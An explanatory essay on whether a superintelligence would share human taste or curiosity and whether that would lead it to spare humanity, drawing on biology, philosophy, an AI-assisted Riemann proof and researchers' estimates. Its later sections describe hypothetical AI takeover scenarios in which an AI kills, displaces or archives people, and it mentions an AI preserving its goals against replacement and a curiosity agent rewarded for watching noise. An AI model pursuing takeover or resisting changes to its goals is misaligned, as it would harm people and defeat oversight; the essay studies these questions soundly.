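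Darwin had a very different account of where taste comes from. He thought female animals choose mates partly out of a "taste for the beautiful", and that over many generations their choices produce ornaments such as the peacock's tail. The ornithologist Richard Prum develops this idea in *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013), which compares how taste and ornament shape each other in animals with the history of human art.

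A taste can spread in this way even if it is useless. Suppose some peahens happen to like long tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails, and their daughters tend to inherit the preference. As the preference becomes more common, long-tailed males get more mates, which spreads both the tails and the preference. The same process could just as easily have spread a taste for short tails.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that ornaments become attractive because they are honest signs of health and vigour. In *Darwin Versus Wallace*, Davis and Arnocky (2022) report that evolutionary psychologists side with Wallace more often than with Darwin. But the evidence that attractive traits signal the qualities they are supposed to is mixed, and Davis and Arnocky think Prum's approach could help explain why. Prum starts by assuming that an ornament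 signals nothing, and asks for evidence before accepting that it is useful.

If Darwin and Prum are right about much of human taste, that taste depends on which mates our ancestors found attractive, and an AI has no history of choosing mates. Wallace's account also gives little reason to expect an AI to share our taste, because an AI would have no use for a sense of which mates are healthy. Schmidhuber's account is more promising for mathematical beauty, since any mind can benefit from a short explanation. Human taste probably has several of these sources, and an AI seems most likely to share the part that has least to do with human faces and bodies.

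### Calculating what is worth knowing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would investigate things it didn't understand. But in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that it wouldn't have to enjoy doing so, because it could calculate the value of information instead.

Suppose an AI is trying to get titanium and must choose between two mines. Mine A will certainly yield 60 tonnes. Mine B has an even chance of yielding 100 tonnes or nothing, an average of 50, so without more information the AI chooses A. If it surveys B first, half the time it finds 100 tonnes there, and half the time it finds nothing and takes the 60 tonnes from A. Its average rises to 80 tonnes, so the AI should do the survey if it uses less than 20 tonnes' worth of resources. If B could only yield 45 or 55 tonnes, the survey would be worthless, because the AI would choose A whatever it found.

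This seems to leave out discoveries that nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt that turns out to contain buried treasure. A curious person might dig there for no particular reason, while the AI would not include the treasure when calculating whether to dig.

They answer that an AI can also learn how often investigations that look pointless turn out to be useful. If one odd patch of ground in 200 has contained something worth 1,000 hours of work, then digging is worth five hours on average, and the AI should dig whenever it takes less time than that. It doesn't need to know what it might find. It could always investigate strange squawking noises but investigate discoloured ground only when this takes little time, and improve this policy as it learned more.

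They also doubt that human curiosity is especially well designed. People found it satisfying to believe that an angry Thor threw lightning bolts, and students now get bored by the equations that explain lightning. Evolution has not had time to make the most useful knowledge the most enjoyable.

Schmidhuber could reply that these calculations take time, and that in a new field an AI has no record of what proved useful. This is a good reason for the AI to use a shortcut, such as spending a tenth of its time on things that seem unimportant. But it can follow such a rule without caring about discovery for its own sake, just as a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them.

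### When to stop trying new things

Boredom is also useful, because it stops people from doing the same thing forever when something better might be available. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could get the same benefit by balancing exploration (trying new options) against exploitation (using the best option found so far).

The standard example is a row of levers. Suppose that each lever always gives the same number of points, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that the AI has 100 pulls. It can expect 500 points whether it sticks with the first lever it tries or gets bored so easily that it never pulls the same lever twice.

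It does much better by trying a few levers and then sticking with the best. On average, the best of *n* levers pays 10*n*/(*n* + 1) points. If the AI decides in advance how many to try, the best number is 13, which gives it

13 × 5 + 87 × 9.29 ≈ 873 points

With a million pulls, the AI should try about 1,400 levers. That is far more exploration in total, but it takes up only about 0.14 percent of its pulls. For the rest, it should keep pulling one lever.

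Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn a billion other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that humans would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

Unlike the levers, the real world changes, so a real AI would have to keep checking whether something better had become available. But it could also calculate how often to check. An AI that needed variety only as a means to something else, and didn't like it for its own sake, would stop seeking it once further searching no longer helped.

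### What training might leave behind

These arguments show that a superintelligence could manage without human curiosity or a human sense of beauty, but not that it would lack them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training may lead an AI to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as evolution did with humans. For example, an AI rewarded for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating.

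They imagine an AI with something like taste. It likes symmetry, though not quite the human kind. It also likes code that uses memory elegantly, because this preference was once useful for a goal that the AI has since outgrown. This would be a real aesthetic sense, since the AI would value such code apart from its use. But they think such drives are very unlikely to match ours.

They also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is less convincing if the AI values discovery as a final goal. By their own goal-preservation argument, such an AI would expect to make fewer discoveries for their own sake after the replacement, and would count this as a loss. It would be more likely to give up curiosity if it regarded the drive only as a tool. Much therefore depends on whether training makes curiosity a final goal or merely a habit.

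### Machines with a reward for curiosity

Developers can build curiosity into a learning agent. Schmidhuber's first such system, in 1990, tried to predict what it would observe next and got a reward whenever its prediction was wrong. This was meant to make it seek out things it couldn't yet predict and learn about them.

But some things are impossible to predict. An agent that watches coin flips will be wrong about half the time however long it watches, so this rule would keep rewarding it for watching something it could never learn to predict. In 1991, Schmidhuber therefore began rewarding improvements in prediction instead of prediction errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching coin flips, because its predictions don't improve.

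A more elaborate system from 1997 had two programs that proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results. The winner took the loser's stake, so each program was rewarded for finding patterns that the other had not learned. Schmidhuber reports that curiosity rewards can help agents collect ordinary rewards faster.

These agents were all curious because their designers put curiosity in the reward function, so they are evidence that people can design such a drive. The 1990 version also shows how easily the design can go wrong, because a rule that seems to reward interest in the world can reward an agent for watching static.

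### Do language models have taste?

Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about what people find beautiful, so they may be able to recognise it. Gangloff asked a model to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. Using only the theorems' statements, the model picked out Mathlib's main results about 76 percent of the time. When it was also given the proofs, it did about as well as the combination of measured features. It did better on lists of famous theorems, apparently because it had learned which results people teach and survey.

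This is the aesthetic equivalent of cognitive empathy. The model can predict which theorems mathematicians will admire, as an art dealer can predict what a client will buy, but the result is no evidence that the model would choose those theorems for itself.

Models have stable habits of their own. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the original proofs. They compared which earlier results each pair of proofs cited, dividing the number cited by both proofs by the number cited by at least one. Two runs of the same model scored about 0.68 on average, while a model and a standard human version scored about 0.37.

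About 40 percent of the AI citations were to definitions and other basic principles, compared with 13 percent of the human ones. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up" and found it in all three models, even with different prompts. Some of the difference may exist because the models were instructed to list everything they used, while human authors leave a lot unsaid. A consistent style also isn't the same as a preference, since people can have consistent handwriting without finding it beautiful.

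### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI has now produced mathematics important enough for experts to argue about its beauty. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean with no explanatory paper, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

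In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge described "seeing all of number theory's beauty brought together" and wrote that Claude had "danced, and sparkled" near the end. He also expected others to simplify the proof massively.

Others who looked at it were less enchanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people ideas they can understand and share, and that millions of lines of code don't do this.

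*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, compares Claude's proof with four others written in Lean. Claude's proof drew on 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the others, and had the largest share of links between fields. Mathematicians admire unexpected connections. But Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a human could.

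Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, described a similar problem three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He includes works of lasting aesthetic value among the goals of mathematics, and complains that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the most interesting ones. He thinks the most valuable stage comes later, when mathematicians give a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

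Taste can also hinder discovery. In April 2026, an amateur's conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro produced a solution to a problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 1196 on a well-known list. Orzel, in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, suggests that human mathematicians had pursued unproductive approaches because they were drawn to fashionable techniques, and wonders whether the desire for elegance makes people miss other proofs too. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), mathematicians then rewrote the AI's argument so that people could read it, and eight of them published a cleaner proof in May.

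These cases suggest that an AI can make great discoveries without sharing human taste, but they don't show that it has no taste. Claude learned from mathematics that people had spent centuries making elegant, and Alpöge guided it towards the right approach. It must have been able to recognise promising steps, but this could be a skill, like a chess program's ability to evaluate positions, that involves no love of elegance.

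### Why line counts are a poor measure of elegance

The length of Claude's proof, 17 million lines, does not prove that Claude has no sense of beauty. Alpöge himself doubted that the proof had to be so long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". He put a written version at about 60,000 pages, after admitting that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

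Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of the proof about 220 times shorter. It has about 76,000 lines and proves exactly the same theorems, as Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They shortened it by rewriting the existing argument, which suggests that a proof's length is a poor measure of its elegance.

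They also released an edition meant to be easier to read, which is about four times longer than the compact one. Good names, separate steps and familiar definitions take up space, but a single line of Lean can make the computer run a long search that no reader would want to follow.

The proof's length also depends on what the library already contains. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needed only 6.6 percent of the original code and the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. If Mathlib had included those tools, the same proof would have looked much shorter.

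In Schmidhuber's theory, too, the relevant length is that of the description in the observer's own mind. A human mathematician might find a proof elegant because its main idea fits in a paragraph, even if the code that checks it runs to 300,000 lines. Claude's internal description of the proof could be long or short, and neither edition shows which.

Sernau and colleagues set out to make the compact edition short, so its brevity doesn't show what Claude would prefer. A better test of Claude's taste would be to give it a finished proof, spare time and no reward for improving the proof, and see whether it looked for a more beautiful one. Even then, it might tidy the proof only because its training had rewarded tidy work.

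## Would an AI that valued beauty or interest keep humans alive and well?

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a superintelligence that valued beauty or discovery for their own sake would want humans around. He founded xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, which puts him in a position to try to build one.

### Musk's argument

In a July 2023 talk on Twitter, Elon Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than "not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined.

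He later added beauty to the list. In a January 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that if AI cares about truth, curiosity and beauty, "it will care about us". Musk argued that truth would keep the AI sane, and gave the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take astronauts to a monolith without telling them about it and decides to deliver them dead. Curiosity, he said, would make the AI foster humanity. He did not explain how beauty would make an AI care about people, and said only that the future would be great. Two months earlier, when an interviewer asked what he meant by an appreciation of beauty, he said it was hard to describe, "but you know it when you see it" (The Singju Post).

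Musk gave the fullest version in a February 2026 interview with Patel. It goes roughly like this:

1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Grok should share that goal.
2. An AI with that goal has to be curious about everything, including where humanity will go.
3. A planet with people on it is more interesting than a planet of rocks, such as Mars.
4. Killing everyone would free up enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike. In exchange, the AI would lose the information humanity contains and never see what people would have done next.

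He called these "only probabilities", and said he didn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are.

The fourth step is the best part of the argument. By Musk's figures, only about half a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. An AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving this planet alone, so even a mild interest in people might seem enough reason to do so.

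Musk repeated the argument in October 2026 on a podcast with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation, he said that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. He said it would probably treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by setting a boundary and mostly leaving them alone. In December he told Tablet magazine that his ideal was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which friendly AIs guard humanity (Huxiu).

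Musk told Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to give them protected zones. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, however, he once used the same comparison as a warning, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others "into a very small habitat". The warning fits the evidence better. *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (Kühl et al., 2017) estimated that West Africa lost four fifths of its chimpanzees between 1990 and 2014. This happened even though hardly anyone wanted it to and scientists found chimpanzees fascinating throughout.

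### The AI's taste may not be ours

People can agree that something is beautiful without defining beauty because they have similar eyes and brains. The male satin bowerbird of eastern Australia also has strong taste. He decorates his bower with blue things, once feathers and flowers and now also bottle tops and drinking straws. He would be much more interested in a blue pen than in the person holding it.

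An AI that learned from human writing should be closer to us than a bowerbird is, but it could know our taste without sharing it. If its urges look "radically different from the human pile", as Yudkowsky and Soares expect in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Musk's argument could fail before the AI compares us with anything.

### Something more interesting to make

Patel agreed that people are more interesting than rocks, but did not agree that they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that the extra robots would all be the same. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds.

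Mowshowitz made the same objection more bluntly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. If the AI cares about variety, it can make its robots different from each other. Musk's argument requires humans to be more interesting than every alternative, but he compares them only with dull ones.

Suppose an AI gives lifeless Mars an interest score of 1 and Earth with humans a score of 100, and could design a new civilisation for Earth that would score 1,000. Musk compares Mars with Earth as it is, but an AI that wanted as much interest as possible would compare Earth as it is with the new civilisation. Earth gets very little of the sun's energy, but the AI would still get ten times as much interest out of that energy by replacing us.

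A taste that developed for one thing can also be satisfied by another. In *Beetles on the bottle* (1983), the biologists Gwynne and Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps on the glass, rather like a much bigger female. The males clung to them and ignored everything else, sometimes while ants ate them. An AI whose training made it enjoy human company might similarly find something else it enjoyed more.

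An AI curious about how civilisations develop without a designer, perhaps because it expected to meet others, would still have a real reason not to destroy us immediately. Humanity is the only such civilisation we know of, and the AI couldn't learn this as reliably from one it had made itself. But it wouldn't need eight billion people for this, and the reason would last only as long as it had something left to learn.

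### Interest that runs out

Schmidhuber thinks AIs will lose interest in humans once they understand them. Musk doesn't discuss this directly, but his talk of wanting to see where humanity goes suggests that humans could stay interesting because they keep doing new things. A civilisation spreading across several planets would take longer to understand than something that doesn't change, such as a painting.

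A superintelligence that wanted to understand people might not keep them alive for long, because it could learn to predict them well or make them easier to predict. Mowshowitz notes that for an AI trying to understand the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer "if the answer is 'nowhere'". Studying something complicated can satisfy an AI's curiosity, but if its goal is to have everything understood, it could also get rid of the complicated thing.

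Musk told Patel that our universe may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it would stop it if it became dull, just as we stop dull simulations. He concludes that humanity should stay interesting. This is an odd belief to hold alongside his idea that curiosity will keep us safe, because if observers switch off what bores them, an AI that kept people because it found them interesting could do the same to them.

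### A record might be enough

An AI that found people fascinating might also be content with specimens. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested it might keep brains in amber or a digital record of Earth. In one scenario they describe, the AI meets aliens in deep space, who buy a copy of the record and run the digitised humans for their own purposes. Those humans could then debate, "in the alien zoo", whether it was technically true that everyone had died. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI.

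People have treated other species in this way. Hunters had nearly wiped out the great auk, a large flightless seabird, for its meat, oil and feathers. By the 1840s, museums and private collectors wanted specimens because so few birds were left. In June 1844, three Icelanders working for a dealer landed on the island of Eldey and strangled the last reliably recorded breeding pair, whose organs are still in a Copenhagen museum.

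However, a lover of beauty may care about more than a thing's appearance. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant tells of an innkeeper who had no nightingale to entertain his guests, so he hid a boy in the bushes to imitate one with a reed. Kant says that once people discover such a trick, nobody can bear to listen to the song for long. An AI that shared this attitude would want real humans rather than a simulation.

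But a dead great auk is still a real one, so valuing the real thing doesn't require keeping it alive. The innkeeper's guests wanted a living bird because only a living bird sings, and Musk could likewise say that a specimen can't show the AI what humanity would do next. That gives the AI a reason to keep humans alive only if it cares about what they would do next as well as what it already has, and if a simulation made from its records wouldn't satisfy it.

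### Interesting lives and good lives

Shin's report compares Musk's idea with "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story about a supercomputer that kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever. The computer hates humans, so it is a poor model of a curious AI, which could be cruel without hating anyone.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow wanted to know how affection develops. *Total social isolation in monkeys* (1965) describes how he and his colleagues raised infant rhesus monkeys completely alone for three, six or twelve months. After a year alone, the monkeys hardly played or interacted with others. Harlow found these animals extremely interesting, but his interest did not protect them from harm.

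Happy people may also be less interesting than unhappy ones. In the November 2025 interview, Musk remarked that history books describe battle after battle, although most of the past was farming. Historians leave out the farming because readers prefer battles, and an AI that arranged human life to be worth watching could share that preference. Mowshowitz asks whether you would have a good time if an AI optimised humanity to be as interesting to it as possible. You probably would not, since even novelists, who are often fond of their characters, rarely give them quiet lives.

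### Kant on liking something without wanting it

Musk seems to value humanity more out of loyalty than because it is interesting. He told Tablet that at a birthday party he once argued to Google co-founder Larry Page that the future must contain humans and not just machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk's loyalty doesn't depend on how humans compare with other things, but his plan for AI replaces it with curiosity, which doesn't commit an AI to any side.

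Philosophers have long distinguished admiring a thing from caring about it. In the *Critique*, Kant imagines someone asking whether you find a palace beautiful. You could answer that you dislike things made only to be gaped at, that rulers wasted the people's sweat on it, or that you wouldn't bother to build one if you were alone on a desert island. Kant says all of this may be true, but none of it answers the question. To judge the palace's beauty, you must consider only whether you take pleasure in contemplating it, not whether you care that it exists. He calls this pleasure disinterested.

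A purely disinterested AI would be less dangerous than a collector, because it wouldn't need to own or improve us. But it also wouldn't mind if we disappeared, so something else would have to make it protect us.

Kant did think that some people care whether beautiful things exist. A person who loves a wild flower for its own sake wouldn't want it to be missing from nature, even if its absence did them no harm. Kant considered a lasting interest in natural beauty the mark of a good soul, though he observed that connoisseurs of art are often vain and self-willed. He thought that people have this interest in nature only if they already have a firm interest in what is morally good, so on his account love of natural beauty is evidence of goodness but doesn't produce it in someone who has none.

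Even wanting something to exist is different from wanting things to go well for it. The difference hardly matters for a painting, which has no point of view, but a person can be well preserved and miserable. Musk told Tablet about another goal, which he had heard proposed years ago at a conference in Puerto Rico: having AI maximise the freedom of action of all humanity. That goal has its own problems, but an AI couldn't achieve it by keeping humans as a collection of specimens.

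### Murdoch and Scarry on how beauty changes the observer

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that beauty and goodness were much closer than this. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she imagines looking out of her window in a resentful mood, brooding on some damage to her prestige. Then she sees a kestrel hovering. Her hurt vanity vanishes, and "there is nothing now but kestrel." When she thinks about the damage again, it seems less important. Murdoch calls this "unselfing". She thought selfish fantasy was the main obstacle to being good, and so anything that draws people's attention outwards helps.

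She thought people could look at each other in the same way. Her example is a woman who considers her daughter-in-law common and noisy. The woman knows that she may be snobbish and jealous, so she makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and delightfully youthful, though the younger woman hasn't changed. This is the best answer to the worry about specimens, because anyone who paid this kind of attention to a person would notice their unhappiness, and wouldn't mistake a brain in amber for a satisfactory human being.

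Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, extends the idea to justice in *On Beauty and Being Just* (1999). Like Murdoch, she thinks beauty makes people stop feeling that they are at the centre of the world. She also thinks people want to protect the beautiful thing and extend this care to things they had overlooked. She emphasises the two meanings of "fair". A fair face and a fair arrangement both involve symmetry, and she thinks the first can teach people to want the second.

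Some experimental evidence supports the claim about selfishness. *An occasion for unselfing* (Zhang, Piff and colleagues, 2014), which takes its title from Murdoch, reports that people who had looked at more beautiful pictures of nature were more generous in games with money than people who had looked at less beautiful ones. The games involved small sums and came just after people looked at the pictures, so the result isn't much evidence about character. Spending time with his paintings doesn't seem to have made Hermann Göring just. He owned more than a thousand, many of them stolen from Jews.

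Murdoch would say that Göring never really attended to the paintings, because he was using them to feed his vanity. That may be true, but it makes her account less useful for safety. If only loving attention counts as real, then an AI with real attention would treat us well, but we would still have to ask how an AI comes to love anyone. Murdoch's woman at the window also has ordinary human concerns, which return in better order when her resentment fades, whereas an AI could have no vanity and still have no concern for others.

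### How people have treated beautiful animals

Humans have long had great power over other species, and our strong feelings about which ones are attractive affect which animals get help. *Human preferences for species conservation* (Colléony et al., 2017) studied donations to an animal adoption scheme at a Paris zoo. Charismatic species attracted more money, but whether a species was endangered made no clear difference.

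Governments also favor popular animals when they fund conservation. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* (Mammola et al., 2020) examined EU conservation projects for animals between 1992 and 2018. Vertebrates received about €970 million and invertebrates €150 million. Per species, vertebrates received 468 times as much. A species' popularity explained spending better than its risk of extinction did. Beauty is only one of the things that make a species popular.

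This benefits popular animals such as the giant panda, which has dozens of reserves in China. The animals around it have not always benefited. According to *Retreat of large carnivores in giant panda distribution landscapes* (2020), leopards have disappeared from 81 percent of the panda reserves where they used to live, and dholes, a kind of wild dog, from 95 percent.

Admiring a species can sometimes endanger it. Hunting usually stops being profitable when an animal becomes rare, because the last few are hard to find. But Courchamp and colleagues (2006) explain in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* that if collectors pay more for rarer animals, the price can rise faster than the cost of finding one, and people keep hunting until none are left. Stuart and colleagues (2006) reported in *Science* that this was happening to a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti. After biologists described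 it as a new species, collectors paid up to $2,000 for one, and hunters brought it close to extinction in the wild.

Pet dogs are a closer comparison with humans under a superintelligence that is fond of them, because owners love their dogs and want them nearby. Breeders gave the pug its flat face and big eyes because people find them adorable. *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* (O'Neill et al., 2022) found that pugs were about 54 times as likely as other dogs to have been diagnosed with the breathing disorder that comes with a flat face.

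Many owners don't notice. In a 2012 study by Packer and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College, 31 dogs had this disorder, and 18 of their owners said their dog had no breathing problem. The study's title raises the possibility that owners see such symptoms as "normal" for the breed. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for Murdoch's view, because these owners looked at their dogs with great affection every day and more than half still missed that the dog was struggling to breathe.

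### When beauty did protect

People have also protected a great deal because they found it beautiful. In 1864, after Carleton Watkins's photographs had made Yosemite Valley famous, the United States gave it to California on condition that the state preserve it for the public. In 1872, after members of Congress had seen Thomas Moran's watercolours and William Henry Jackson's photographs of Yellowstone, Congress made it the first national park, though most of those who voted for it had never been there.

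Whales may be the best example in support of Scarry. In 1970, the biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, an album that sold extremely well and became part of the campaign against whaling. Whaling countries voted in 1982 to suspend commercial hunting. Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimated that the humpback population that breeds off Brazil had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to nearly 25,000. Much of that recovery was due to an earlier ban on hunting humpbacks, and by 1982 few industries still needed whale oil. But people who had thought of whales as a source of margarine began to care what happened to them after hearing them sing.

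Women bought hats trimmed with feathers because the feathers were beautiful, and hunters killed birds to supply them. In 1886, the ornithologist Frank Chapman counted hats on two walks through New York and found feathers on 542 out of 700. Hunters shot egrets in the nesting season, when their plumes were at their best, and left the chicks to starve. Campaigners publicized the starving chicks, and sympathy for them did much to make women stop buying plumes. The United States banned most killing of migratory birds in 1918.

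Parks are also safest where nobody badly wants the land for something else. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) found that protected land across 147 countries tended to be higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than the rest of each country's land. When San Francisco wanted a reservoir, it chose Hetch Hetchy, a valley inside Yosemite National Park that the naturalist John Muir thought almost as beautiful as Yosemite Valley. Muir campaigned against the dam for years, but Congress approved it in 1913, and the valley is still under water.

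The parks are most worrying as a model because officials removed the Native American peoples who had lived in Yosemite and Yellowstone for thousands of years. The historian Mark David Spence describes in *Dispossessing the Wilderness* (1999) how they did this to give visitors the untouched wilderness they came to admire. The government pushed Native peoples out of Yellowstone within about a decade of creating the park. In Yosemite Valley, the Park Service tore down the last Native village in 1969.

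## How much compassion, and of what kind, would be enough?

Many people who wanted to save the humpback whale cared about it only a little, but even that helped because few industries still needed whale oil. A superintelligence might also care about humans only slightly, and its concern could still protect us if sparing us meant giving up almost nothing.

### How little it would take

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks a trace of concern might be enough. He argued this in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about why an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them.

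Sunlight is the easiest part to calculate. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and it would have to leave a gap to keep the Earth alive. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and is at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

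π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

The AI would therefore lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

The gap would have to follow the Earth as it moved. If the collectors couldn't manage that, the AI would need to leave a gap all the way round the Earth's orbit. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) puts this at about 4 parts in 100,000, which is still very little but nearly 100,000 times as much as a gap that moved with the Earth. Collectors would also fail and drift, so the AI would have to keep clearing the gap. If it lost interest in us, the Earth could gradually go dark even if the AI never decided to darken it.

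Christiano thinks an AI that spared humanity would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would ruin the climate and kill a lot of people by accident. Keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month, and in that time some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach. Altogether, he guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone.

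For humanity, a trillionth would be about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would willingly spend far more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment, respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist and treating fictional characters well.

### Affording it and wanting it

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies to people who think an AI would leave us alone simply because the solar system is so large. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, to the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for only about two billion of them, and a gift to you would probably not be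 among them.

What matters is whether an AI would want to keep people alive. If it did, even a small solar system would provide enough energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food would take more, but there would be plenty of sunlight to spare.

Christiano agrees that the outcome depends on whether the AI cares at all, but he thinks it might, for several reasons. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we can observe, and he thinks they would give weaker creatures far more than a millionth of their resources. AIs will probably have messy collections of preferences, which gives kindness many chances to be among them. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind. Such a small amount of kindness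 would hardly ever affect an AI's performance, so training would put little pressure on AIs to lose it.

He does take one objection seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to see when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If they train it long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, it will eventually stop being kind.

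Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He observes that the number of horses fell dramatically after people invented the car, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. He agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would keep humans around, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

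Farm animals are a difficult case for Christiano's argument, because people care a little about cows but still kill them for food. Christiano accepts this, and claims only that people wouldn't kill cows for an arbitrarily small benefit. An AI that cared slightly about humans would therefore spare us only while it had little to gain from killing us.

### What slight concern would not prevent

An AI could have a bigger reason to kill people while it was still taking power from them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how many people would die if AIs that didn't share our goals took over. He considers three causes:

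| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Would slight concern prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth unlivable | 15% | Usually |
| The AI kills people to take or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already killed everyone | Probably not |
| The AI wants people dead, or changes them so much that they are effectively dead | 4% | Probably not |

Greenblatt puts the total chance of extinction at about 25 percent. If humanity survived, he would expect about 35 percent of people to die. Overall, the expected share of people killed is therefore

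25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them, or expect someone else, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing people. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be in a great hurry, or competing with other AIs that would overtake it if it slowed down. It might also never get round to helping, just as people and organisations are bad at pursuing goals that hardly matter to them.

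Even if a small motive kept people alive, they might lose most of what they have. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but storing people as digital copies might use only a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might store them as copies, or keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and other people reach very different numbers from similar reasoning. One reader gave a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would have any such motive, and only about 1 percent that it would get one from its training. Levin, writing on LessWrong in 2026, estimated that about 89 percent of people would die in a takeover. He expects people to fight back if the oceans start to boil, so the AI would have to exterminate them or stop. Billions would die and the rest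 survive, he argues, only if the AI cared enough to spare a defeated enemy but not enough to avoid the slaughter. He compares this with fatal airliner crashes. About half of them kill everyone on board, and few kill only a third or half of the passengers.

On Levin's view, a middling amount of compassion isn't much use. He also doubts that an AI would calculate so carefully, since today's models often misbehave when they are confused or playing a malicious character. Greenblatt thinks strong concern could greatly reduce the deaths in a takeover, but he gives only about a 30 percent chance that an AI would put even a thousandth of its resources into keeping people alive. Slight concern is most useful after the AI has taken over, when humans can no longer get in its way.

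### Would it want humans as they are?

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects such an AI to make a version of humanity that it likes better, and he doesn't count this as survival.

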